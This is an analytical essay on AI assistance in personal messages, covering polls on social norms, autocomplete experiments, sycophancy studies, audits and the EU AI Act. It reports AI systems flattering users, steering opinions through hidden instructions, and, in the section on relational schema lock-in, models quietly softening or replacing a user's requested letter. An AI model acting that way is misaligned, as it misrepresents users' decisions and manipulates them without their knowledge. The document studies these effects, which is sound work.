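Claessens and Tai, both critics of AI-written messages, told the Associated Press that AI could be justified for couples who don't share a native language and for people with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. The public seems to agree about translation. In YouGov's April poll, 29% of adults would not consider using AI to translate text, while 52% would not let it write an email. The case for people with dyslexia is based less on survey evidence than on the point that they don't care less because they struggle to write.

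AI may also help shy people, though the evidence comes from a few interviews, not studies of people with diagnosed social anxiety. Jimmy, a 27-year-old technician, felt embarrassed to ask other people for help, as if he owed them a favour, but didn't feel this way with AI. He had also found it hard to pick up on hints and kept asking AI what to do next. He believes he wouldn't have a girlfriend without it. Another interviewee liked that AI never loses patience with repeated questions.

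The same people may face particular drawbacks. Coco wondered whether the fluent person in her AI-assisted conversations was really her, and whether people would accept her without the AI. People who rely on AI because they are afraid to speak up may be especially prone to that doubt. Second-language writers can lose some of their own style. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions made Indian participants' English more American. Anyone who pastes a partner's texts into an AI tool for interpretation shares private words without the partner's consent.

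### Norms by occasion and closeness

YouGov's April poll gives a rough idea of which uses Americans rule out for themselves.

| Task | Have used AI for it | Would consider it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text into another language | 26% | 38% | 29% |
| Draft or proofread written content | 24% | 32% | 39% |
| Get advice on a personal matter | 25% | 19% | 50% |
| Write an email to someone | 20% | 23% | 52% |
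| Generate poetry or lyrics | 13% | 24% | 56% |

More people reject AI for writing an email "to someone" than for drafting or proofreading in general. They may object to AI when another person will receive the message, or they may object more to "write" than to "proofread". People can also refuse to use AI for a task without disapproving of it, for example because they never write poems. Still, the order fits other evidence. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that people were most comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks, such as proofreading, and that age made only a slight difference.

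The surveys, interviews and experiments suggest that people widely accept AI for translation, correction and routine work messages. Most people disapprove of it for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Birthday cards and thank-you notes are more disputed. Some users compare using AI to choosing a nice greeting card, while others object, as did the wife who discovered that ChatGPT had written every card and apology from her husband for months. In the most popular reply to her post, the commenter objected mainly to his lying about it.

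The disapproval extends to some public speech. Pew asked half of its sample to imagine that they liked a local candidate's speech and then learned that the candidate had used AI to write it. Of those asked, 71% said they would feel less favourable toward the candidate. Most voters presumably know that politicians employ speechwriters, so the objection can't be only that the candidate used someone else's words.

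People in close relationships disagree mainly about what AI use reveals. Most of the 26 interviewees took it as a sign of effort. One was moved almost to tears when she found that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. A minority called it perfunctory or a shortcut, although they had all used AI in this way themselves. The interviewees were much less critical than Claessens and colleagues' participants, probably because the interviewees were all users and were thinking of people who seek advice and then use their own words. In the collection of posts about romance, where AI had often written the words, negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones.

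Studies also differ on whether people judge themselves or others more strictly. Purcell and colleagues' American participants were slightly stricter with themselves, whereas Cardon and Coman's participants were more lenient about their own AI use at work than about other people's. The first study asked about altering one's text, voice or face, and the second about congratulating a team. People may therefore allow themselves AI for duties but not for self-presentation, though neither study tested that explanation.

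Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai on the confession project, says people should not use AI for their wedding vows if they would be uncomfortable telling their partner. This rule would exclude most of what Hass's participants felt guilty about, but it is too strict for someone who has done nothing wrong and is ashamed of their dyslexia. It also depends on current expectations. If partners came to assume that vows were written with AI help, more people would be comfortable admitting it without behaving any better.

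### What people don't tell researchers

People tend to under-report conduct that embarrasses them, which seems to include sending AI-written love letters. The true share of people who have sent an AI-written apology could therefore be well above the share reported in polls of personal messaging.

Whether people approve of AI assistance is also a poor predictor of whether they use it. The people who wrote notes for Tai's box evidently had misgivings but used AI anyway. People also don't reliably predict their own reactions, as the disclosure paradox in the experiment about JT showed.

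The interviews and public posts also come from narrow samples. The interviewees were aged 19 to 30 and mostly Chinese. The researchers who collected the romantic posts used search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they acknowledge that secret and disputed cases are probably overrepresented as a result.

Pollsters could reduce under-reporting with a list experiment, a standard method for sensitive questions. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have sent my partner an apology that AI wrote". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.0, about 10% of people have sent such an apology, and nobody has had to admit it. The method needs large samples, but comparing its result with answers to a direct question would show how much people under-report.

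## Experiments on how assistants change users' opinions and relationship choices

Interviews with users such as Coco can't show what those users would have done without a chatbot, and the interviews miss any influence that users don't notice. Experiments can address both problems because researchers can give similar people different assistants, or none, and compare what they think afterwards. Some experiments cover opinions on public issues, and others cover users' own quarrels and friendships.

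### Autocomplete that takes a side

This line of research began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

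People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone, and they also moved towards its side in a survey afterwards. Of those with the positive assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average shift was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced.

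*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education, some of them with an assistant that favoured testing. Afterwards, the opinions of those who had the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the opinions of people who wrote alone. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes this experiment in detail.

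About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They may have differed from the rest to begin with, but they had probably leaned against the assistant's view, since people in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. That makes their shift more striking.

To test whether the assistant changed opinions only by giving people arguments they hadn't heard before, the researchers showed another group the same arguments as a list before they wrote. The list changed opinions less than autocomplete did, so new information can't explain the whole effect. People may have read the list less carefully than suggestions that appeared as they wrote, but that would also be a way autocomplete influences people more than ordinary reading does.

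Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't identify the psychological cause. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Or the assistant's arguments may have been the easiest to remember when they took the survey.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, to track how far each person moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the assistant leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while people who wrote alone did not. The effect doesn't seem limited to unfamiliar subjects, since many people already have views on the death penalty.

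Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

The researchers had expected a warning to help, as warnings sometimes do with misinformation. They told some participants before the writing task, and others immediately after it, that the assistant was biased. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who got no warning. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since it divided its participants among several conditions. But warnings may fail because people who know the suggestions are slanted still don't know what they would have thought without them, and so don't know how much to correct. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might work better beside each biased suggestion.

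### How suggestions redirect a writer

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write by having 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant. They then interviewed each person while replaying a recording of the session, pausing at each suggestion to ask what the writer had been thinking.

Suggestions appeared when people stopped typing, which was often when they were working out what to say next. Reading the suggestion made them lose their own thought, and they began considering whether they agreed with it instead of what they wanted to say. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

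Participants readily accepted the assistant's suggestions. Some accepted a sentence because it was well written, or because it didn't contradict anything they had planned to say. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". People then shortened what they had accepted or added examples from their own lives, so the assistant's idea ended up in the writer's voice and with the writer's own evidence.

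The assistant sometimes influenced what participants wrote about even when they rejected its suggestions. Two participants disliked what it offered and wrote counterarguments. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete or change anything, but they could not control which ideas the assistant offered them.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections and staying in touch. The 2023 researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so these differences are good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about.

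The odds that a person wrote about a topic were 3.97 times as high if they saw at least one suggestion on it. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned addiction, for example, that would raise the share to about 50%. When only the words people typed themselves are counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the share from 20% to about 29%. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete shows suggestions about addiction to someone who has already started a sentence about it.

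Assisted writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They seem to have spent much of the typing time they saved on reading suggestions.

### From essays to private messages

None of these experiments asked people to write to someone they knew, so applying the results to private messages is extrapolation. For example, after a quarrel with her friend Daniel, Ruth might type "I think we should" and the assistant might suggest "take some time apart". If she reacts like the writers in the interviews, she will consider whether she agrees with the suggestion instead of asking herself what she wants. If she sends it, she may later take the message as evidence that the friendship matters less to her than she thought.

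The effect may be weaker in private messages than in the essays. Ruth knows far more about Daniel than most people know about fracking, and he can reply and correct her. Many private messages also express no opinion that an assistant could change. Science News suggests that such influence may not matter much in a banal email.

The assistants in the experiments were also unusually persistent in promoting one side. The first version that Jakesch and colleagues tried switched sides when the writer argued strongly against its assigned opinion, so they inserted another hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to prevent this. An ordinary assistant might go along with Ruth. Hohenstein and colleagues found that smart replies had little influence on what people typed themselves.

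On the other hand, people are often unsure what they feel after a quarrel. Jakesch and colleagues discuss a theory that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour mainly when those attitudes aren't firmly formed. This fits someone who can't tell whether she is angry or hurt better than someone with a settled view of her oldest friend. The experiments also measured opinions soon after a single writing task, so they don't show whether the effects would accumulate or fade if Ruth used an assistant every day for years.

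Researchers could test this more directly by asking people to write to a friend about a minor disagreement. Half the assistants would lean towards reconciliation and half towards complaint, and participants would rate how close they felt to the friend before and after writing.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The evidence on relationship advice is more direct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, later published in *Science*), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with users and approve of their conduct more than is warranted. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done.

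On general requests for advice, human answers approved of the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 47 higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 86%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models said the person was not at fault in 51% of cases. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model approved far more often than people did.

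The models also judged actions that the researchers considered potentially harmful, such as deceiving someone. When they clearly approved or disapproved, they approved 47% of the time. A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 actions, so it explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of the full set. Cheng and colleagues report that their general finding holds under other definitions, including ones that count implied approval.

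Two experiments tested how this approval affects people. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict that the Reddit community had judged to be their fault, and read an AI answer that either approved of their conduct or did not. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic, and checked that the sycophantic version approved about as often as commercial models. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people who got sycophantic answers and those who did not.

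| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repair meant steps such as apologizing, putting things right or changing one's own behaviour. The differences for real conflicts are smaller but more relevant to everyday use, and they are still large enough to matter. They may arise because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If Ruth's chatbot never mentions the fish, she may not think about what Daniel lost when she cancelled.

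Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers about equally objective (Fortune, 2026), so they could not easily have protected themselves from the sycophancy. Asking a chatbot for an outside opinion may therefore be worse than asking nobody, if the user mistakes agreement for independent judgement.

However, the experiments don't show that sycophancy alone caused the differences. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic answer sided with the Reddit community against the user. This criticism could explain some of the gap if it made people more willing to apologize, rather than approval making them less willing. An additional study in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In that study, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot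 or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

These results don't directly contradict each other. Ruth could feel more in the right without blaming Daniel more, for example if she decided that the cancelled dinner was nobody's fault. But the second result makes it less certain that a chatbot's agreement is harmful in itself, rather than because it deprives people of useful criticism.

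Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions and did not check whether they later apologized. Being less willing to apologize is not always bad. Someone whose partner mistreats them may need to hear that they did nothing wrong, and in the study of real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's account.

### Three weeks of agreement

Myra Cheng told Stanford Report (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. Experiments with a single conversation can't test whether that happens. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies of 3,075 Americans, including a three-week study that came closer to testing it.

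The shorter studies suggest how chatbots might compete with friends. People said they wanted understanding and recognition much more from those close to them than from AI, but a sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than a neutral one. In another study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

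In the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people.

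Ibrahim and colleagues think people came to judge their friends against a chatbot that always seemed to understand. Their data fit this explanation. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt only 0.13 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives, compared with 0.56 points for the neutral chatbot. But they did not feel significantly less understood by the people in their lives than the neutral group did. If Ruth were in this position, she might be less impressed by how well Daniel listens, even though he listens as well as before.

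A difference of 0.19 points is small, equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. Their main comparison was with an unusual chatbot, which they made neutral by using a second program to remove approving language from its answers. The result therefore doesn't show that people who use an ordinary chatbot become less satisfied with their friends than people who don't use one.

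### Influence by design and influence from training

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers decided which opinion the assistant should promote. Jakesch and colleagues did this with hidden instructions only a sentence or so long, and a company or government could do the same. This deliberate influence pushes all of the assistant's users in the same direction. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can also favour an opinion by accident.

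Chatbots can become sycophantic even if no one wants to change users' minds, because developers train them partly on which answers users prefer, and users like approval. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

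Training can turn a modest preference like this into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose 55 out of 100 users want a chatbot to take their side and 45 don't. If developers reward only the more popular answer, and the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, it will get the most reward by taking everyone's side. This outcome isn't inevitable, because developers can also reward other qualities. Cheng and colleagues argue that training and commercial incentives favour sycophancy, but their experiments tested its effects on users, not its causes.

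A biased assistant would push Ruth and Daniel towards the same opinion, while sycophantic chatbots could push them apart. If each asked a chatbot about their quarrel, it might tell each of them that they were right, and both might wait for the other to apologize. None of these studies tested what happens when both people in a conflict get such advice.

The distinction between deliberate and unintended influence is not always clear. If a company discovers that flattery keeps users coming back and leaves it in place for that reason, it has chosen to influence them, even if it did not plan to at first.

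### When the assistant resists a change of mind

An assistant that remembers its user can give too much weight to what the user said before, which Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls "relational schema lock-in". This is the opposite of sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now. The relational schema is the assistant's picture of its user, including their habits, commitments and relationships, and of how it usually helps them. Lock-in occurs when the assistant lets this picture override a new instruction without the user's permission.

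Yang tested six language models with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. After ten rounds of discussion, the executive asked for a letter that contradicted the position they had reached, such as an offer to take Alex back. GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 because it usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Without the earlier discussion, the five models that Yang could still test wrote every letter, so the discussion must have caused the resistance. However, the executive gave no reason for the change of mind, so a human assistant might have asked about it too.

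Of the 197 letters the models delivered, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested. Most of these softened the message without reversing its decision, for instance by adding an apology or self-blame. In a second scenario, a simulated company founder decided during the conversation not to sell shares to the public. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email stating this decision. Another 36 included an email that announced a pause or delay instead, and the other 45 did not include the email.

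To see whether people would send such letters, Yang ran an experiment in which 360 people managed an imaginary investment. They wrote a letter supporting it with an assistant, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted. For one group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference.

| What people did | Assistant wrote the cancellation | Assistant wrote a suspension instead |
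|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation letter | 53 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Sent a suspension letter | 0 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Sent nothing | 7 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but it isn't clear that the letter changed their minds. Among people who got the right letter, 26 of 60 also said at the end that they preferred suspension, which suggests that many weren't strongly committed to an imaginary decision. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves and could only send it, hold it or ask for changes.

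People who got the altered letter did not feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds any more than people who got the right one did. This resembles the result of the autocomplete experiments, although here the assistant may have changed what people did without changing what they wanted.

All of Yang's tests used business letters, so applying them to friendships is again an extrapolation. Suppose Ruth has told her assistant for months how much Daniel means to her, and then decides to end the friendship. The assistant's draft might say she needs some space instead of ending the friendship, or add an apology she doesn't feel. She would probably read it more carefully than a letter about imaginary money. But if she dreads sending the message, she may welcome a gentler version, and Daniel would then respond to a decision she had not made.

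Ruth would be better off if the assistant objected openly. In Yang's experiment, open objections led many people to send nothing, but every letter they did send carried out the decision they had asked for.

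## Whether users, developers and rules can check an assistant's influence

Ruth can notice when an assistant openly objects to her message and overrule it. But most users in the experiments on opinions and advice did not notice they were being influenced, so any check would have to come from closer reading, a warning, the developer, an outside tester or the law. The largest study of such checks, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), measured perceptual distortion, a systematic difference in how readers see the same writer depending on whether AI helped with the text. It also examined four possible safeguards.

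The research consisted of five studies of UK adults. In three, 2,939 people wrote political opinions with and without AI. For two of those, 11,091 other people rated the texts without knowing who or what had written them. Another 8,798 people took part in the last two studies, on trust and persuasion.

### The same writers with and without AI

In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received the rating, the reasons or the whole paragraph and wrote its own version. The writers edited this version until it reflected their opinion, then chose which paragraph they would rather use.

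Readers answered 29 questions about each paragraph and its author. Since every writer produced both kinds of text, differences between people who use AI and people who don't can't explain the results. The main comparison left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have used the AI version. Including those cases gave similar results.

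AI help changed all 29 ratings. The table shows some of the changes.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is open to other views | −0.8 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

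AI also made writers seem more privileged. Readers thought they were better educated and richer, and the odds that readers took them for native English speakers were 4.1 times as high with AI. For example, if 80% of readers would have taken a writer for a native speaker from the writer's own text, about 94% would with AI.

Readers' impressions of different writers also became more alike, with the spread of ratings narrowing on 22 of the 29 questions. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, partly because AI helped hesitant writers most. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. Part of that difference may be chance, since a writer whom a few readers happened to score unusually low would tend to score higher on a second paragraph even without AI.

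Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. This counts against the possibility that AI simply expressed people's opinions better than they could, although when writers preferred the AI version, they said in 52% of cases that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

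### Review, warnings and instructions

The obvious safeguard is for people to read a draft before they send it, but writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so saving effort can't be the only reason.

They accepted AI text that made their writing seem clearer and their political opinions seem more extreme, although they had rated the second effect much less acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance was 80.8 for seeming clearer and 35.0 for seeming more extreme.

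Ruth would probably read an apology to Daniel more carefully than a paid participant reads a paragraph meant for strangers, but reading more closely may not help her much. A sentence that sounds slightly surer than she feels contains no mistake for her to correct, and because she already knows what she means, she can't see how it will look to someone who doesn't.

Writing her own draft first would help more. When the assistant received only a rating or a list of reasons, it moved readers' ratings up or down by about 10 points on average. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. Switching to another assistant would make little difference, because the three models' averages were between 8.6 and 8.8 points.

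Röttger and colleagues tested warnings in a second study, with 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a disclaimer before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the disclaimer mentioned changes that writers tend to like, changes they tend to dislike, or both. None of the disclaimers reliably changed how often people edited or preferred the AI text. Warnings about biased autocomplete had similarly failed to keep it from influencing people's opinions. With roughly 150 to 185 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The warnings were also general, and a tool that marked the sentence where "I'm not sure" had been removed might work better, but this study didn't test one.

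In the third study, 769 new writers gave the assistant their reasons, and 2,543 readers rated the results. In one condition, the researchers added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the assistant not to distort the writer's position. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the instruction had either a small effect or none.

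Another study also suggests that instructions are not enough. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the original's meaning and voice. All of the models still pushed opinions in a consistent direction on many topics, such as towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers scored the posts with classifiers rather than human readers, so the two studies found a similar problem by different methods.

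### Choosing among several drafts

The safeguard that worked in the third study was reranking, in which a program generates several drafts and selects one. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from their main study to train two reward models, which are models that predict how people will score something. One predicted how readers would place a draft on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (in favour). The other predicted, from the writer's list of reasons, how readers would have placed the paragraph the writer would write alone. For each draft $k$, the program then calculated

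$$\delta_k = |s_k - 50| - |s_{\text{own}} - 50|$$

Here $s_k$ is the predicted score of the draft and $s_{\text{own}}$ is the predicted score of the writer's own paragraph. A positive $\delta_k$ means the draft makes the writer seem more extreme than their own paragraph would. The program multiplied the size of the error by 0.688 if the draft was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme. It then chose the draft with the lowest result.

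Suppose a writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A draft that scores 76 is 6 points too extreme, so its penalty is 0.688 × 6, or 4.1. A draft that scores 62 is 8 points too moderate, so its penalty is 0.448 × 8, or 3.6. The program would choose the second draft because its penalty is lower. The formula uses only distance from neutral, so it would not penalize a draft that argued the opposite case equally strongly, but such a draft is unlikely when the assistant has the writer's reasons.

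Reranking cut the polarising distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers strictly preferred the AI text in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

This is probably because readers' impressions are linked. In these studies, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). One change of wording can produce several of these impressions. If Ruth writes "I think I may have been a bit unfair about the money" and an assistant shortens it to "I was unfair about the money", she sounds clearer and more confident, but she also admits more than she meant to. A program that restores "I think" and "may" undoes the excess admission, but also the added clarity and confidence.

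As a side effect, reranking reduced the gains in confidence by 27.3%, in clarity by 26.9% and in apparent knowledge by 16.7%. In general, the more closely an impression was linked to seeming extreme, the more reranking weakened AI's effect on it.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distortive assistants unless someone resolves this trade-off. That may be too pessimistic, since writers still strictly preferred the reranked text almost half the time, and some users might choose a "sound like me" setting if a company offered one. But a company that made it the default would risk losing users to a rival whose drafts they liked better. Reranking also corrected only a distortion that the researchers already knew about and had thousands of human ratings for.

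### Trust, persuasion and small changes at scale

In the fourth study, 802 readers played a trust game in which they could send up to 20p of real money to the writer of each paragraph they read. They sent 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. The fifth study measured the opinions of 7,996 people before and after they read such paragraphs. AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale.

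Both effects depended on how much AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer.

| Difference between AI-assisted and unaided text | Little distortion | Much distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent, out of 20p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Change in readers' opinions, out of 100 points | No significant difference | +2.87 |

These averages don't describe typical AI use, because the researchers picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. They also didn't assign distortion at random, and it was greatest where people's own writing was weakest, so the right-hand column partly compares good AI text with poor human text. Distortion may therefore reflect how much the writer needed help rather than cause the extra trust.

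The trust result differs from that of Purcell and colleagues, whose players sent slightly less money to writers who had used AI. Those writers were making promises about money, while the readers here saw political arguments that AI had made clearer and more informative. It isn't obvious whether an apology is more like the promises or the arguments.

All five studies used political opinions and assistants from 2025. Assistants may distort personal messages differently. The loss of anger could matter more in a complaint to a friend than in a paragraph about vaccines, and an apology that sounds confident and optimistic could seem glib. A friend also knows the sender and won't judge her education by one polished text.

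Changes too small for a user to care about can still matter if an assistant makes them for millions of people. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. Each person holds an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step, it becomes a mixture of the person's original opinion, with weight $\lambda$, and the opinions in other people's posts. The assistant edits each post from $x$ to $mx + (1-m)\nu$, which moves it part of the way towards a fixed position $\nu$. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

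$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

Suppose average opinion is 0.4 and the assistant moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.6. One round of editing raises the average post by 0.02. Over repeated rounds, average opinion rises by 0.038 if people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, and by 0.095 if the weight is 0.1. The effect builds because edited posts change people's opinions, and the assistant then edits the new posts they write from those changed opinions.

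In simulations with real follower networks, where 60% of users edited their posts with AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Nobody has observed this outside simulations, and the model fits public posts better than private messages. But it shows why a person who checks only her own texts could approve every edit and still miss the overall effect.

### Developers' rules and outside tests

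Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar a model from steering users towards its own agenda, including by omitting or stressing certain views. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out manipulation and hidden agendas. Its honesty rules apply to Claude's own sincere assertions, but not to persuasive essays and similar text written at a user's request.

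Such rules don't clearly cover Ruth's apology to Daniel. The words are her assertion, so a draft that makes her sound surer than she is doesn't count as a lie by the model. The draft need not reflect a hidden agenda either. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions most likely arise because developers train models to write what human raters prefer, and the three companies' models almost always changed readers' impressions in the same direction. A ban on hidden agendas doesn't cover an unintended side effect of training.

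Testing could detect an assistant's influence on messages, but the tests have to examine the text it edits. Well-known company evaluations of political bias and sycophancy score what a model tells its own user. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the opinions models expressed when asked directly were a poor guide to how they edited, correlating only moderately with the bias they added to other people's posts (r = 0.41). For example, the models were positive about atheism when asked, but tended to make users' posts less favourable to it.

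Outside researchers ran the published tests that come closest to covering messages to third parties, though three of the four researchers on the Röttger studies also work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Readers in those studies judged strangers' political paragraphs, and Yang tested business letters. None of these tests used messages between people who know each other.

Outside testers can sometimes also find the cause of a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a button on X that uses the Grok model to give readers background on someone else's post. Grok's developer has published the instructions behind the button, so the researchers could rebuild the feature and remove the instructions one at a time. They used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and had another model classify Grok's statements. Grok supported pro-life posts more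 often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Most of the gap came from one instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, and without it the bias was no longer statistically significant.

Such an audit is much harder if a company keeps the assistant's instructions secret. Outsiders can still measure how the assistant changes a set of messages, but they can't easily tell whether the cause is the model or a sentence recently added to its instructions.

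### What disclosure law requires of private messages

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers disclosure of AI use, became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT notes that the amending regulation that postponed other parts of the Act left this date in place. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes a narrow exception that gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December to start marking the systems' output.

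The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the article applies. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

If Ruth asks a chatbot to write an apology and pastes it into a text to Daniel, the EU AI Act doesn't require her to tell him, because people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act. The chatbot must make clear to Ruth that it is an AI, but the European Commission doesn't count Daniel as interacting with the chatbot, because Ruth passed on its words.

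If Ruth's agent sends the apology by itself, however, its provider must have designed it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The guidelines list managing correspondence among the tasks covered and suggest a label at the top of an email. For messages that mix AI and human writing, the duty does not apply if a person has "properly reviewed" the AI's text and sent it, but merely having the chance to review it is not enough.

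The law therefore treats messages differently depending on whether a person has checked them. This makes sense if the aim is to ensure that someone takes responsibility. It does less to ensure that a message reflects what the sender thinks, since writers in the Röttger studies left 77% of AI paragraphs unchanged. The guidelines' section on agents and chatbots also doesn't define proper review, so it is unclear whether a glance before pressing "send" would count.

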